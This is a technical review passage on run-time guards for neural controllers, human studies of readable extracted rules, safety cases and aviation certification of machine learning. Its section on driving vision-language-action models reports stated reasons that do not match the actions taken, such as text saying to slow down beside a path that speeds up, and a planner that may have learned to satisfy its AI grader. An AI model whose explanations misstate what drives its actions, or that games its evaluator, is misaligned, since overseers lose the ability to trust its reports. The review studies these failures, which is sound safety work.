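### Fifteen simulated systems

Zhu and colleagues tested guards on 15 systems, with 1,000 runs of 5,000 steps each. On seven of the simpler ones, such as a motor and a satellite, the network never failed and the guard never intervened. The other eight were:

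| System | State variables | Failed runs, network alone | Interventions | Added running time | Steps to settle, guarded network | Steps to settle, rules alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quadcopter | 2 | 182 | 185 | 6.4% | 7 | 10 |
| Pendulum, 23° limit | 2 | 60 | 65 | 9.7% | 44 | 59 |
| Cart-pole | 4 | 47 | 1,799 | 5.6% | 681 | 1,913 |
| Self-driving car | 4 | 61 | 236 | 4.7% | 146 | 514 |
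| Lane keeping | 4 | 36 | 64 | 8.7% | 375 | 644 |
| Platoon of 4 cars | 8 | 8 | 8 | 3.2% | 8 | 10 |
| Platoon of 8 cars | 16 | 40 | 1,080 | 6.1% | 39 | 55 |
| Oscillator with filter | 18 | 371 | 93,703 | 21.3% | 694 | 1,135 |

No run failed with the guard in place. The last two columns show why one might guard a network instead of replacing it with the rules. On cart-pole, the rules alone are safe but take almost three times as long to bring the system to rest.

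The guard rarely intervened. Its highest rate was 1.9% of steps, over five million steps on the oscillator. The pendulum needed about one intervention for each run that would have failed, so a single correction was usually enough. The eight-car platoon needed 27 per such run, because the network often output another unsafe action right after a correction. For the oscillator, Zhu and colleagues judged that 74% of interventions prevented an unsafe decision. They attributed the unnecessary ones to a rule shaped more by the penalty for unsafe states than by the network.

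The absence of failures is weaker evidence than it looks, because the simulations seem to have used the same equations as the proofs. If so, the test could have revealed a programming error but not an error in the equations.

Extraction helped to find the rules. For a version of the pendulum with a weak motor, Zhu and colleagues tried many times to train a safe linear rule directly and failed, but they found one quickly when they used the network as a guide. Engineers can also design a guard from their own knowledge, without extraction, as they did on the Boeing 777.

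### If the model or the measurements are wrong

The guarantee holds only if the machine moves as the model predicts. When Zhu and colleagues made the pendulum 0.3 kg heavier, they extracted a new guard in 581 seconds, whereas training a network of that size took at least 1,500 seconds. They knew about the extra weight, but if ice built up undetected on a wing in flight, the guard would keep using the old equations.

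The usual remedy is to allow for disturbances of limited size, as in the previous section. If gusts can push the cart up to 0.1 further than predicted, the rule still keeps it on its track, but the monitor has to reject any network action with a predicted position beyond 0.9. Zhu and colleagues include disturbances in their third condition, but assume someone can estimate the limits by fitting a normal distribution to observations. A normal distribution has no largest value, so a limit obtained this way holds only with some probability.

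The monitor also needs an accurate measurement of the current state. If the cart is at 0.9 but the sensor reads 0.7, the monitor will approve a move of 0.2 to the right and the cart will leave the track. An engineer can allow for small sensor errors, as for gusts, but that allowance doesn't cover a camera system that misses an obstacle altogether. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) therefore applies the Simplex idea to perception, using a learned perception system and a safety component that work together.

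### Small invariants and large systems

A safe guard can still be useless if its invariant is too small. For example, if the only provable invariant for a car is the set of states in which it is parked, the guard will never let it drive. More flexible barrier functions usually give larger invariants. On the pendulum, raising the barrier polynomial's degree from 4 to 8 reduced interventions by about a quarter, from 40,542 to 30,787. (The main results for the pendulum list only 65 interventions, and Zhu and colleagues don't explain the difference.) On the self-driving car, the same change reduced interventions by only 4% and raised the added running time from 7% to 27%.

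Higher-degree polynomials are more flexible, but their number of coefficients grows quickly with the number of variables. A polynomial of degree 8 has 45 coefficients for the pendulum's two variables and 735,471 for the eight-car platoon's 16. For the platoon, the search at degree 8 had found no invariant after two hours, but it found one at degree 4, which needs 4,845 coefficients.

The monitor can avoid the need for an explicit invariant by simulating, before it passes on an action, what would happen if the backup controller took over afterwards. The action is acceptable if the backup would bring the machine to a known safe condition without breaking a limit on the way. *Safe CPS from Unsafe Controllers* (2021) uses checks during operation so that nobody has to verify the backup controller in advance. These checks require more onboard computation and must finish before the next action is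 due.

A neural network can also learn the barrier function, but that network then needs verification too, which brings back the difficulties of verifying large networks. *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically* (2025) reduces the work by checking the learned function only over a short horizon ahead of the running system. If the check fails, it must do so early enough for another controller to take over.

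Learning can also make a guard less cautious. Many guards limit how fast a machine may approach the edge of its safe set. If $h$ is the remaining margin, the condition is

$$\dot{h} \ge -\alpha(h)$$

With $\alpha(h) = 0.5h$, a robot may approach a wall at up to 5 metres per second from 10 metres away, but only 1 metre per second from 2 metres away. Engineers usually choose $\alpha$ by hand. Zhao and colleagues, whose controllers enforce such conditions in a final layer, train $\alpha$ with the controller. In a simulation of a simple moving point, this controller performed better than a guard with a fixed $\alpha$ and never broke the conditions. Training $\alpha$ makes a known safe set more usable but does not help to find one.

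### Guards in aircraft

The best-known guard in service protects against human error. Auto GCAS, the automatic ground collision avoidance system of the US Air Force's F-16 fighters, predicts the aircraft's path over the terrain. If a crash is imminent, it takes control from the pilot, rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5 g. It entered the fleet in 2014, and *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023) credits it with saving 13 pilots. It acts only after a human pilot would have acted, so it rarely interferes with a mission. It contains no machine learning, and its rules do not imitate the pilot.

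Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, describe flight tests of a less abrupt guard on the X-62, a modified F-16, in September 2024. The guard continually simulates a backup manoeuvre, a level turn through 180 degrees, and works out the smallest safety margin $h$ along the way. The command that reaches the aircraft is a mixture of the pilot's and the backup's, in which the backup has the share

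$$\lambda = e^{-\beta \max(0,\,h)}$$

The constant $\beta$ sets how early the guard intervenes. If $\beta$ is 2 and the margin is 0.5, the backup's share is 37%. At a margin of zero, it is 100%.

A human pilot tried to break the guard's limits, and the guard completed all 14 test points. In one test, the pilot tried to fly above a ceiling of 22,700 feet and then below a floor of 18,700 feet, but the aircraft stayed between them. Another test set a limit of 4 g. In the simplified flight model, capping the command at 4 g guarantees that the aircraft never exceeds that limit. The real aircraft exceeded it by a fraction of a g because it responds to commands with a lag that the model did not fully capture. The excess was harmless, but it shows that a guarantee proved on a model may not hold exactly for the real aircraft.

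No neural network was flying in those tests. *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024) applies a related guard to a neural flight controller, but only in a simulation of the X-62. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network* (2022) analyses the risks of a planned flight test with a neural network. The plan restricts the test to two aircraft and prearranged scenarios, and some flights replace the network with a scripted controller to test the guard by itself.

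Unmanned aircraft have had an industry standard for this approach since 2017. The current edition is ASTM F3269-21, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021). It calls the approach run-time assurance and uses "complex function" for anything that cannot be certified by ordinary means, such as a neural network or a person. The designer surrounds this function with four trusted components: an input manager that checks the sensor data, a safety monitor, a switch and a recovery function.

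Several of its provisions deal with the weak points above. The input manager has to reject impossible values, such as a compass heading of 400 degrees, and compare measurements with one another. The designer has to account for every delay between the sensor and the end of the recovery. The designer should also prevent "chattering", or rapid switching back and forth, which is roughly what happened in the eight-car platoon. To prevent this, *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) proposes handing control back only once the system is safe and stable.

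The standard also limits the conditions in which the aircraft may operate. If the monitor works at speeds up to 200 knots and the recovery function works only above 60 knots, the system covers 60 to 200 knots, and the designer must ensure that nobody relies on the system outside that range. Nagarajan and colleagues explain that the trusted components must meet the level of assurance that the complex function would have needed. For a safety-critical controller, this is the highest level in aviation, so the guard has to be simple enough to reach it.

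The recovery function does not have to resemble the complex function, so rules extracted from a network could serve in that role on the same terms as rules written by hand. But ASTM warns designers not to use a guard to make up for a poor complex function. A guard can keep a drone with a badly trained network away from the ground, but the drone may spend the whole flight in recovery and never deliver its parcel.

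## Do readable rules help people judge a controller correctly?

Reading a controller's rules can help people predict single decisions, but it is a much less reliable way to tell whether the controller is safe. In one experiment, people who checked written rules for simulated robots did slightly worse than they would have by approving every set of rules unread. Rules have been more useful to engineers who use them to identify possible problems and then test for those problems on the controller itself.

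### Liking, trusting and predicting

Readers may like an explanation, trust the system more because of it, or become better at predicting what the system will do and finding its faults. Experimenters usually measure liking and trust with ratings, but to measure prediction they need questions with right answers, such as "Will the car brake here?" Only correct answers to such questions show that the readers' trust is warranted.

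Suppose that one automatic braking system works well and another misses stationary obstacles. Drivers rate their trust in both systems at 3 out of 5. After they read a list of readable rules for each system, both ratings rise to 4. The drivers are still no better at telling the two systems apart, and those in the faulty car are worse off because they now trust it more.

The distinction between plausibility and faithfulness comes from *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020), which is about language-processing systems. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people's ratings cannot establish faithfulness because the raters don't know how the system reaches its decisions. In *"How do I fool you?"*, Lakkaraju and Bastani (2020) found that rules which closely match an opaque model can still mislead people about what the model relies on, and so persuade them to trust a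 model they would otherwise reject.

### Can people tell whether rules keep a robot safe?

Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL*, asked 62 adults to check rules for robots playing capture the flag on a grid. The rules were specifications in signal temporal logic, a formal language for requirements with time limits, such as "reach the flag within 20 steps". A specification limits which paths the robots may plan but does not choose their moves.

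Each participant judged 30 cases. A case showed the starting positions and a specification for the blue team, and the participant had to decide whether every path that met the specification would win the game. To win, a blue robot had to bring the flag home without running into a red robot, and the red robots never moved. Participants could answer that the specification was valid, that no path could satisfy it, or that it allowed paths on which blue loses. They earned a fixed $5 plus 67 cents for each correct answer, and the top scorer earned another $25.

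Suppose a specification requires a blue robot to reach the flag within 20 steps and be home within 40, but doesn't mention the red robot standing between the flag and home. Many of the paths it permits win, but it also permits a path straight through the red robot, so the specification is invalid. To notice this, the reader has to look for a missing requirement.

Participants got an average of 13.6 cases right, or 45%, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Half of the specifications were valid, so someone who answered "valid" every time would have scored about 15. Participants also tended to answer "valid", so they were right more often than wrong on valid specifications and wrong more often than right on specifications that allowed blue to lose. Both effects were large. Siu and colleagues call this an affirmation bias. In a safety review, it leads people to approve something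 unsafe, which is the more dangerous kind of error.

It made no significant difference whether a case showed the specification as a raw formula, an indented English translation or a decision tree, or whether the specification had 17 symbols or 49. With 62 participants, the experiment could have missed a small benefit from trees, but it does not support the common assumption that the tree format itself makes a specification easy to check.

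People more familiar with formal methods scored somewhat higher (a correlation of 0.28), but they tended to be overconfident. Across all participants, confidence was almost the same for right and wrong answers (a difference of 0.09 standard deviations), so a reviewer who feels sure is hardly more likely to be right than one who doesn't.

Predicting a decision tree's next action is easier than the participants' task, because a tree gives one action in each state while a specification allows many paths. The result is more relevant to choosing the property that a solver will prove, because deciding whether a property rules out everything unsafe is very close to what the participants did.

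Siu and colleagues also looked at 25 papers from 2012 to 2022 that claimed temporal logic makes systems interpretable. None had tested the claim on anyone other than the people who wrote the paper. Older studies of Z, another specification language, tested people with training. In one, students on a specification course were right about 89% of the symbols, 79% of the logical implications and 63% of the incomplete operations. In another, trained computer scientists fell back on everyday reasoning when a formula referred to things in the real world. A meaningful variable name such as "distance to obstacle" helps readers understand a rule, but this finding suggests it can also lead them to assume that the rule does what a sensible driver would do.

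### When seeing the rules makes errors harder to notice

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh et al., 2021) reports a series of experiments that distinguished people's ability to predict a model's output from their ability to notice its mistakes. The 3,800 participants estimated apartment prices with the help of a model. All the models gave identical predictions, but some displayed only a few features of the apartment and others displayed many. Some participants could also see how the model calculated its price, while others saw only the result.

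In a study of apartment price predictions, people who saw the workings of a model with few features were better at predicting its output. They did not follow its advice more closely, so by this measure they didn't trust it more. They were also worse at noticing and correcting the model's large mistakes, apparently because the extra information overloaded them. Estimating apartment prices differs from making control decisions, and participants didn't have to react within seconds. But an operator who can recite a controller's rules may likewise fail to notice that they are wrong for the situation ahead.

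In *The Utility of Explainable AI in Ad Hoc Human-Machine Teaming*, Paleja and colleagues (2021) had people work with a simulated robot in the building game Minecraft. Some participants could see the robot's policy as a decision tree. Explanations improved people's awareness of what the robot was doing, which is a form of prediction. Whether this helped the team depended on the person's expertise. Novices benefited, although they also had more to attend to, while experts did worse with the explanation. Paleja and colleagues conclude that, for experts, the information wasn't worth the attention it required.

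Both findings suggest that it matters when people read the rules. An engineer who studies a decision tree for an afternoon has time to work through an unusual case, but a safety driver who consults the same tree while the car is moving takes attention away from the road.

### Following a tree is not predicting the network

In the experiments so far, people saw the rules that produced the behaviour. An extracted tree only approximates the network, so readers may understand the tree perfectly and still be wrong about the network. *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling* shows how easily an experiment can fail to check whether readers are right about the network.

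The researchers extracted a tree from a network that plays Ms. Pac-Man and recruited 30 people with training in reinforcement learning. In each of four trials, participants saw the tree and a game state, and had to work out which action the tree would choose. The researchers recorded how long this took and how many answers matched the tree's choice. Afterwards, participants rated their trust in the tree from 1 to 5.

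The paper works through one such state:

```
feature 12 =  8,493.874   at most 14,173.283?   yes
feature 4  =    530.958   at most  2,304.729?   yes
feature 2  =  5,753.206   at most  6,694.608?   yes   ->  action 7
```

Anyone who can compare two numbers can answer correctly by following the tree. Its features are 16 numbers that a neural network computes from the screen image, and none has a stated meaning, so the reader cannot tell whether feature 12 relates to a ghost, a pellet or a wall. The accuracy score therefore measures whether people can follow the tree's rules. Measuring whether they can predict the network would have required comparing their answers with the network's actions, including in states where the network and the tree choose different actions.

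The trust rating has a similar limit because it concerns the tree rather than the network. The study's design also calls for showing people paired clips of the network and a surrogate playing, and asking for a trust rating for each. Such ratings may mostly reflect which one plays better, and this tree scored slightly more points than its network.

Qian and colleagues used the same design with 50 participants for *ReShap*, but the materials seem to be mixed up. The four questions give values for features 2, 4 and 12, while the tree they supposedly refer to starts by testing feature 13, so nobody could take the first step. The values do fit the tree in the earlier paper. In the second question, feature 12 is 6,892.5, feature 4 is 765.0 and feature 2 is 6,187.5, which leads to action 7 in that tree. If so, the participants' answers and trust ratings apply to the old tree and are not evidence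 about the surrogate that *ReShap* presents.

The same paper uses a language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, to turn a path through the tree into ordinary English. In the explanation for one state, the agent chose action 7 because feature 13 exceeded its threshold while features 7 and 11 fell below theirs, which is described as a "high-certainty scenario". "High-certainty" here means that the network had chosen action 7 in 99.7% of the training samples that reached this leaf. The text reads smoothly, but it presents the tree's tests as the agent's reasons and still gives the reader no information about ghosts or pellets.

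Lunar Lander would have been a better subject for a human test because its inputs are physical quantities. One of the extracted trees fires the main engine if the craft is sinking faster than 0.1 and is not rotating faster than 0.02 in one direction. People can compare this rule with what they know about landing and use it to predict what the network will do in a new state. An experimenter could check how accurate these predictions are and compare them with those of a second group that had only watched the network fly. This would show whether the rules had taught people anything that observation had not.

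### What language models can judge

Lopez-Miguel and colleagues used six language models in place of human readers to rate ORCAID's rules. They prompted each model to act as an expert in robotics and control, described the task, and showed it two controllers labelled A and B. They asked for scores, short justifications and a verdict on which controller was more understandable, verifiable and trustworthy, but did not tell the models how well the controllers performed. All six models chose ORCAID's rules over an ordinary tree on seven of the nine tasks, and they split evenly on the other two, Hopper and Half Cheetah.

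Ratings like these make it possible to compare many sets of rules on the same questions with little effort, and the written justifications may draw attention to an odd rule that a person can then check. But the judges never saw the network or a single run of either controller, so their scores can only reflect plausibility, meaning how convincing the text is. A set of rules that completely misrepresented its network could have earned the same scores.

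The Pendulum task shows the risk of misjudging readable rules. The judges saw ORCAID's four-rule controller, printed earlier, whose torque can drop by about half of the motor's maximum when the velocity barely changes. When asked whether transitions between regions are smooth and predictable, they still gave it an average of 3.7 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for the ordinary tree. One judge described ORCAID's overall strategy as "coherent and robust".

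The same judge called the ordinary tree "untrustworthy for a real-world deployment", although ordinary trees earned slightly more reward than ORCAID's rules on this task. The judges also scored how easy it would be to diagnose a failure, giving ORCAID 4.3 and the tree 1.7, but they did not try to diagnose one.

Language models could also take a test with right answers, such as calculating the torque on each side of a boundary or finding a fault planted in the rules. Success would show that the text contains the necessary information, but not that human readers would find it. People may well make different mistakes than language models do.

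### Driving models that give their reasons in words

Some vision-language-action models, which are neural networks that turn camera images and instructions into movements, now write out their reasoning in plain language before they act. Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, examined such reasoning in driving. They call reasoning functional if it improves the driving and faithful if it reflects the process that actually selects the movement, and reasoning can have either property without the other.

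In their set-up, the planner receives an observation $o$ and writes a description of the scene $z_1$, a justification $z_2$ and a manoeuvre $z_3$, such as "keep lane" or "yield". It then outputs a path $a$ for the car. They posit that a faithful planner works as a chain in which each step depends only on the one before:

$$p(a, z \mid o) = p(z_1 \mid o)\; p(z_2 \mid z_1)\; p(z_3 \mid z_2)\; p(a \mid z_3)$$

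This definition implies a test in which someone overwrites "keep lane" with "turn right" and the path must turn right, whatever the camera shows. The standard is extremely strict. "Turn right" doesn't specify how sharply the road bends, so any planner that can stay on the road must also use the image directly.

Because such interventions are impractical during training, Foutter and colleagues instead check five pairs for consistency: the scene and its description, the description and the justification, the justification and the manoeuvre, the manoeuvre and the path, and the justification and the path. An output passes only if all five pairs are consistent.

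They prove that a planner that is faithful in their sense always passes if the checks are perfect. However, an unfaithful planner can also pass. Suppose a planner brakes because it detects the brake lights of the car ahead, but writes that it is yielding to a pedestrian. If there is a pedestrian at the kerb, all five pairs fit even though the stated reason is false. Removing the pedestrian from the image would expose this, because the car would still brake.

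Consistency is also less clearly necessary than the proof suggests. A planner might mistake a fallen tree for a shadow, write that the lane is clear and drive on for that reason. Its explanation would be faithful but would fail the first check because the description is wrong. The proof excludes this case by assuming that a faithful planner's description always fits the scene. The first check measures accuracy, which is valuable but distinct from faithfulness.

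Foutter and colleagues began with a human evaluation of Alpamayo, an openly available driving model. For 200 samples, an annotator compared the model's outputs before and after reinforcement learning and judged whether the reasoning fitted the scene. Reinforcement learning often improved the planned path even when the reasoning was unchanged or had become worse. If the reasoning determined the path, the two should improve together more reliably.

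They then trained their own planners with Pinocchio, a model that rewards consistency. The results below come from about 20,000 driving scenes in Germany. Gemini 3.1 Pro classified each pair as fitting or not. The error is the average distance between the planned path and a human driver's.

| What the training rewarded | Justification fits the manoeuvre | Justification fits the path | All five pairs fit | Path error |
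|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing beyond imitation | 95.1% | 43.2% | 27.7% | 6.12 |
| Accurate paths | 95.5% | 59.1% | 43.4% | 4.17 |
| Reasoning that matches an expert's | 97.4% | 64.8% | 57.5% | 4.28 |
| Consistency (Pinocchio) | 97.3% | 71.1% | 61.4% | 4.32 |

The first two columns show why written reasons can be so convincing. The justification almost always fits the manoeuvre written after it, so the text makes sense. But the justification often doesn't fit the path the car would actually take, which readers can't tell from the text.

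The gains from Pinocchio call for some caution because Gemini both supplied its training labels and scored the final results, so the planner may partly have learned to satisfy Gemini. In a check on 100 samples, Gemini agreed with the majority of four human annotators in 87% to 95% of cases, depending on the pair. The annotators agreed only moderately with one another, at 0.48 to 0.69 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, which suggests that whether a reason fits an action is often a matter of opinion.

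The test closest to an intervention used 66 scenes that Gemini had edited to add a hazard, such as a fire on the road or a falling cyclist. The Pinocchio planner's path responded appropriately in 21 scenes (31.8%), and its reasoning did in 12 (18.2%). The planner both responded to the hazard and gave the hazard as its reason in only 5 (7.6%). So in 16 of the 21 scenes where the path responded, the text did not correctly explain why.

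Foutter and colleagues report that this is 1.6 times the rate of Alpamayo, but that is five scenes against three. In one scene with a cyclist, the planner trained only on accurate paths generated text saying it should slow down, then a path that sped up. Alpamayo generated text saying it would yield, and a path that steered without braking. All of these tests used recorded scenes, in which the car's actions don't change what happens next.

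This study did not ask anyone to predict a car's behaviour from its explanation, but a passenger who believed the planner's justification would often have expected a different path from the one the planner chose. This mismatch cannot occur when a decision tree controls the car directly, because the rule people read is also the rule that computes the action. It can occur when the tree only approximates a neural network that controls the car.

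### Finding and mending faults

The best evidence for readable rules comes from engineers who use them to look for faults. Adding just one node fixed the flawed Pong tree, and a readable program for the same game let its developers find and replace a misused variable. Both changes corrected the controller directly because the rules themselves were in control.

Rules can also reveal weaknesses in a network that remains the controller. Lopez-Miguel and colleagues demonstrated this on Swimmer, a simulated robot that moves through a fluid by bending its two joints. An ORCAID model with a single cut divided the robot's states into two regions. The researchers set the robot to typical states in an interactive viewer and recognised one region as the power stroke, in which the body is folded and produces thrust, and the other as the recovery stroke.

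A swimmer is symmetrical, so a body folded to the left should behave like one folded to the right. The researchers therefore mirrored the condition for the power stroke by changing the sign in front of one joint's angle. The rule's torques replaced the network's whenever the mirrored condition held, and the network controlled the swimmer in all other states. A significantly higher return would mean that the original torques had been poor in the mirrored region, presumably because the network had not fully learned the symmetry.

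The full experiment automated this search. A program picked 25 mirrored versions at random, ran each for 500 episodes and compared the returns with those from 1,500 episodes of the network alone. If no version helped, it tried again with a larger set of rules. With one mirrored region at a time, the search eventually found an improvement in all nine runs on Swimmer, by at most 2.5%. On Hopper it also succeeded in all nine, six of them with a single cut, and the best improvement was 5.8%. With ordinary trees, the search found improvements on Hopper only when the trees had at least three levels of tests, but the best improvement was larger, at 9.1%. The search found no weakness on Reacher with either kind of rule.

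These rules did not have to be faithful. A model with a single cut copies the network crudely, but every suspected weakness was tested on the network itself. The experiment is weaker evidence for the value of reading rules, since a program did the searching. Hopper moves only forwards, so mirroring its posture doesn't correspond to any obvious symmetry, and the improvements there may come more from trying many variations than from understanding. Readable rules do let an engineer see where the weakness lies. The engineer can then keep the mirrored rule as a permanent correction or retrain the network with examples from that region.

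Readable rules help accident investigators most when the rules themselves were controlling the robot. Suppose a delivery robot hits a kerb, and its log shows that the kerb was 0.8 metres away at the last decision. The investigator follows the decision tree and finds that the robot kept its speed of 1.2 metres per second because the distance was above a threshold of 0.7 metres. Raising that threshold would correct every robot that uses the same tree, although someone would have to check what else the change affects.

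If a network was driving and the tree is only a copy, the same path shows what the tree would have done. The investigator first has to run both on the logged state. If their actions differ, the tree cannot explain the accident. Even if they match, the 0.7-metre threshold is only a suspected cause, because the network may have kept its speed for another reason. The investigator can test this by rerunning the network with the distance changed to 0.6 metres and everything else fixed. If the network still keeps its speed, the investigator has to look for another cause.

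## What evidence would a safety case need?

Anyone who wants to operate an autonomous machine has to convince someone else, usually an assessor or an authority, that it is safe enough. They usually do this with a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. The argument gives the reasons why the evidence (test results, proofs and records) supports each claim about the system.

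Suppose that a delivery robot drives at up to 1.5 metres per second, and that a small decision tree controls its speed. Ten times a second, the tree applies the brakes if the measured distance to an obstacle is 1 metre or less. The claim is that on dry pavements the robot never hits a stationary obstacle. The argument divides this into four smaller claims:

| Smaller claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The sensor detects every obstacle and measures its distance to within 0.1 m | Trials with many kinds of obstacle |
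| The tree brakes whenever the measured distance is 1 m or less | A proof, which for a tree this small means reading it |
| The brakes slow the robot by at least 2 m/s² | Measurements with worn brakes and a full load |
| The robot does not drive on wet pavements | Tests of the rain sensor that stops it |

In the worst case, an obstacle is 0.9 metres away but the sensor reads just over 1 metre. The robot keeps its speed for another tenth of a second and covers 0.15 metres. Braking then takes 1.5² ÷ (2 × 2) = 0.56 metres, so the robot stops 0.19 metres from the obstacle. The argument depends on all four claims, only one of which is about the tree.

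### What each use has to show

The evidence a safety case needs depends on what the rules are for. If a neural network controls the robot and a decision tree only approximates it, reading the tree does not prove when the robot will brake.

| Use of the rules | Claim | Evidence it needs | Evidence that does not suffice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replacing the network | The machine is safe when the rules control it | A proof about the rules and the machine, or tests of the two together | Test hours with the network in control; a high agreement rate |
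| Proof by proxy | The network is safe because the rules are | A proof about the rules, plus exact equivalence or a proven error bound that the proof allows for | An agreement rate from samples; equal returns |
| Guarding the network | The machine stays in its safe set whatever the network outputs | A proved invariant, a verified monitor and switch, and justified limits on sensor errors, delays and disturbances | Agreement between guard and network; failure-free simulations that use the same equations as the proof |
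| Explaining the network | Particular readers can predict or diagnose the network well enough for a particular task | Comparisons with the network in ordinary, rare and altered states, and tests in which readers predict what the network does | Short rules; trust ratings; showing that readers can follow the tree |

Evidence that is sound in one row can be worthless in another. A manufacturer might have 10,000 accident-free flight hours with a network and then replace it with a tree that agrees with it 98% of the time. Those hours do not show that the tree is safe, because the 2% of cases where the two disagree might include a manoeuvre that prevented an accident.

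The claim in the last row is about people, so it rarely supports the main safety claim directly, but it can matter a lot if the argument relies on an operator taking over in time.

### How much testing is enough?

If a controller fails with probability $p$ in each of $n$ independent trials, the chance of seeing no failure at all is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper limit on the failure rate is the value of $p$ at which this chance falls to 5%:

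$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

After 300 trials without a failure, for example, an engineer can be 95% confident that the failure rate is at most 1%. The same rule gives the number of trials needed for other claims:

| Claim, at 95% confidence | Trials needed if nothing goes wrong |
|---|---|
| A collision in at most 1% of runs | 300 runs |
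| A disagreement rate of at most 0.00005 | 60,000 decisions |
| A failure in at most one run in a million | 3 million runs |
| At most one failure in a billion flight hours | 3 billion hours |

A single disagreement among the 60,000 decisions would raise the number needed to about 95,000.

The rule requires independent trials, but successive states of one run are not independent. Suppose a drone makes 50 decisions a second, and its network differs from the tree only in strong crosswinds. Two ten-minute flights produce 60,000 decisions. But wind changes slowly, so if both flights took place in calm weather, the sample contains only two observations of the weather. With two trials, the 95% upper confidence limit on the share of flights with strong crosswinds is 78%, so the 60,000 matching decisions do not show that disagreements are rare.

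The simplest remedy is to count each run as one trial. The per-step rate of 0.00005 was meant to limit the added risk over 200 steps to 1%. If the network and the tree choose the same action at every step in 300 independent runs, we can be 95% confident that at most 1% of runs contain a disagreement. This takes 300 × 200 = 60,000 decisions, the same number as before, but no longer requires any assumption about successive states.

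The sampling also makes the tree unnecessary. The network was in control during those 300 runs and never failed, so the runs directly support the claim that it fails in at most 1% of runs. Direct testing is also easier to pass, because a disagreement that causes no failure doesn't count against the network. Sampling agreement therefore takes at least as many runs as testing the network itself to put an upper limit on its failure rate.

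Neither method can establish the failure rates required in aviation. For large passenger aircraft, the target for catastrophic failures is about one per billion flight hours. A thousand aircraft flying day and night would need over 340 years to complete 3 billion hours, and the design would have to stay the same throughout.

Simulation is faster. A thousand computers, each running a thousand times faster than real time, would complete 3 billion hours of simulated flight in 125 days. But the result would apply only to the simulated aircraft. If the simulation leaves out a kind of icing that brings down a real aircraft once every ten million hours, those simulated hours will not reveal it.

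A proof covers every state in a set, so it removes the need to count trials. But it relies on assumptions about the sensors and the physics, which engineers still have to support with measurements.

### What aviation authorities ask for

Aviation authorities look at how software was developed as well as how it performs in tests, because they do not expect testing alone to show that it is safe. *What it will take to certify AI for commercial aviation*, in Military & Aerospace Electronics, explains that developers have to connect the software's behaviour to documented requirements and show by testing that it meets each one. They also have to test how the software handles equipment failures, invalid inputs and degraded sensor data.

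Neural networks do not fit this approach well. *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation by the standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE on their joint draft for machine learning in aircraft and air traffic management, states that people cannot directly understand the design of a trained model or trace its details back to what the system is supposed to do.

Extracting a small tree makes the rules readable but doesn't justify their thresholds. Anyone can read a rule that applies the brakes below 0.73 metres, but the 0.73 came from a fitting algorithm, so an engineer can't trace it to a requirement. Someone would have to derive a safe minimum distance from the brakes, the sensor and the speed, as in the delivery robot's safety case, and check the rule against it. This is practical for ten rules, but hardly for the thousands in VIPER's tree for Half Cheetah.

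The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) set out its expectations in a concept paper whose second issue appeared in March 2024. The paper's central idea is "learning assurance", the planned and systematic work of finding and correcting errors in the learning process. This work should establish, with adequate confidence, that the trained system meets its requirements, handles data it has not seen, and remains robust. The definition does not require a mathematical proof, though one could be strong evidence of robustness.

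The concept paper also calls for different explanations for different audiences. Engineers, certification authorities and accident investigators need detailed information about how the model works. Pilots and air traffic controllers need information that suits the task and arrives in time to be useful. Both kinds of explanation must be reliable and must concern how the system "produces its results". A tree that chooses the same action as the network for different reasons would not meet that requirement, even if pilots found it clear.

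A safety case needs other evidence besides explanations. EASA calls learning assurance a prerequisite for explaining a model, because explanation is impractical without confidence in how the model performs. Explanations should help engineers strengthen the link between inputs and outputs, detect remaining bias and show that there is no unintended behaviour. A tree extracted from the network could help with all three, but it can only suggest that the network has no unintended behaviour, because a fault may lie where the tree and the network differ.

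EASA's list of possible methods for explaining a single output includes local approximation, which fits a simple model to the network's behaviour near one input. The simple model is a surrogate, so EASA accepts surrogates as explanations in principle. However, EASA describes the list as illustrative, and the methods mainly concern networks that process images.

EASA also has two objectives for surrogate models, but they cover nearly the reverse situation. Engineers in aircraft design often train a model to imitate a slow physics simulation. They must then document the simulation's accuracy, and identify and mitigate the extra uncertainty that the surrogate introduces. EASA calls such a model "another step away from reality". An extracted tree that stands in for a network is also an approximation of an approximation, so an applicant who relied on one should expect similar questions. EASA also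 warns that strong discontinuities make it hard to build a good surrogate, and a tree's output jumps at the boundary of every region.

These expectations do not yet provide a route to approval for the most critical controllers. Aviation software is assigned a level from A, if a failure could be catastrophic, to E, if a failure would not affect safety. EASA wrote that it would initially accept supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples, only at level C or lower. It would accept unsupervised learning, which uses no labels, only at level D. It left reinforcement learning, which produced most of the networks discussed so far, to a later issue of its guidance.

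EASA also rules out lowering the level of an item inside the machine-learning component, so a verified guard would presumably have to be outside that component to reduce the demands on the network.

The joint draft from SAE International and EUROCAE has similar limits. It covers only supervised learning models that stop learning before deployment, and only up to level C. It takes a "performance-based approach", with thresholds for acceptable error, and leaves out human factors. It therefore emphasizes measured performance and a controlled development process much more than explanations or formal proofs.

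A tree extracted by VIPER or ORCAID learns from labelled examples, with the network's decision in each state treated as the correct answer. The tree might therefore fall within the draft's scope even though the network was trained by reinforcement learning and falls outside it. An assessor would still have to ask why anyone should regard the network's decisions as correct.

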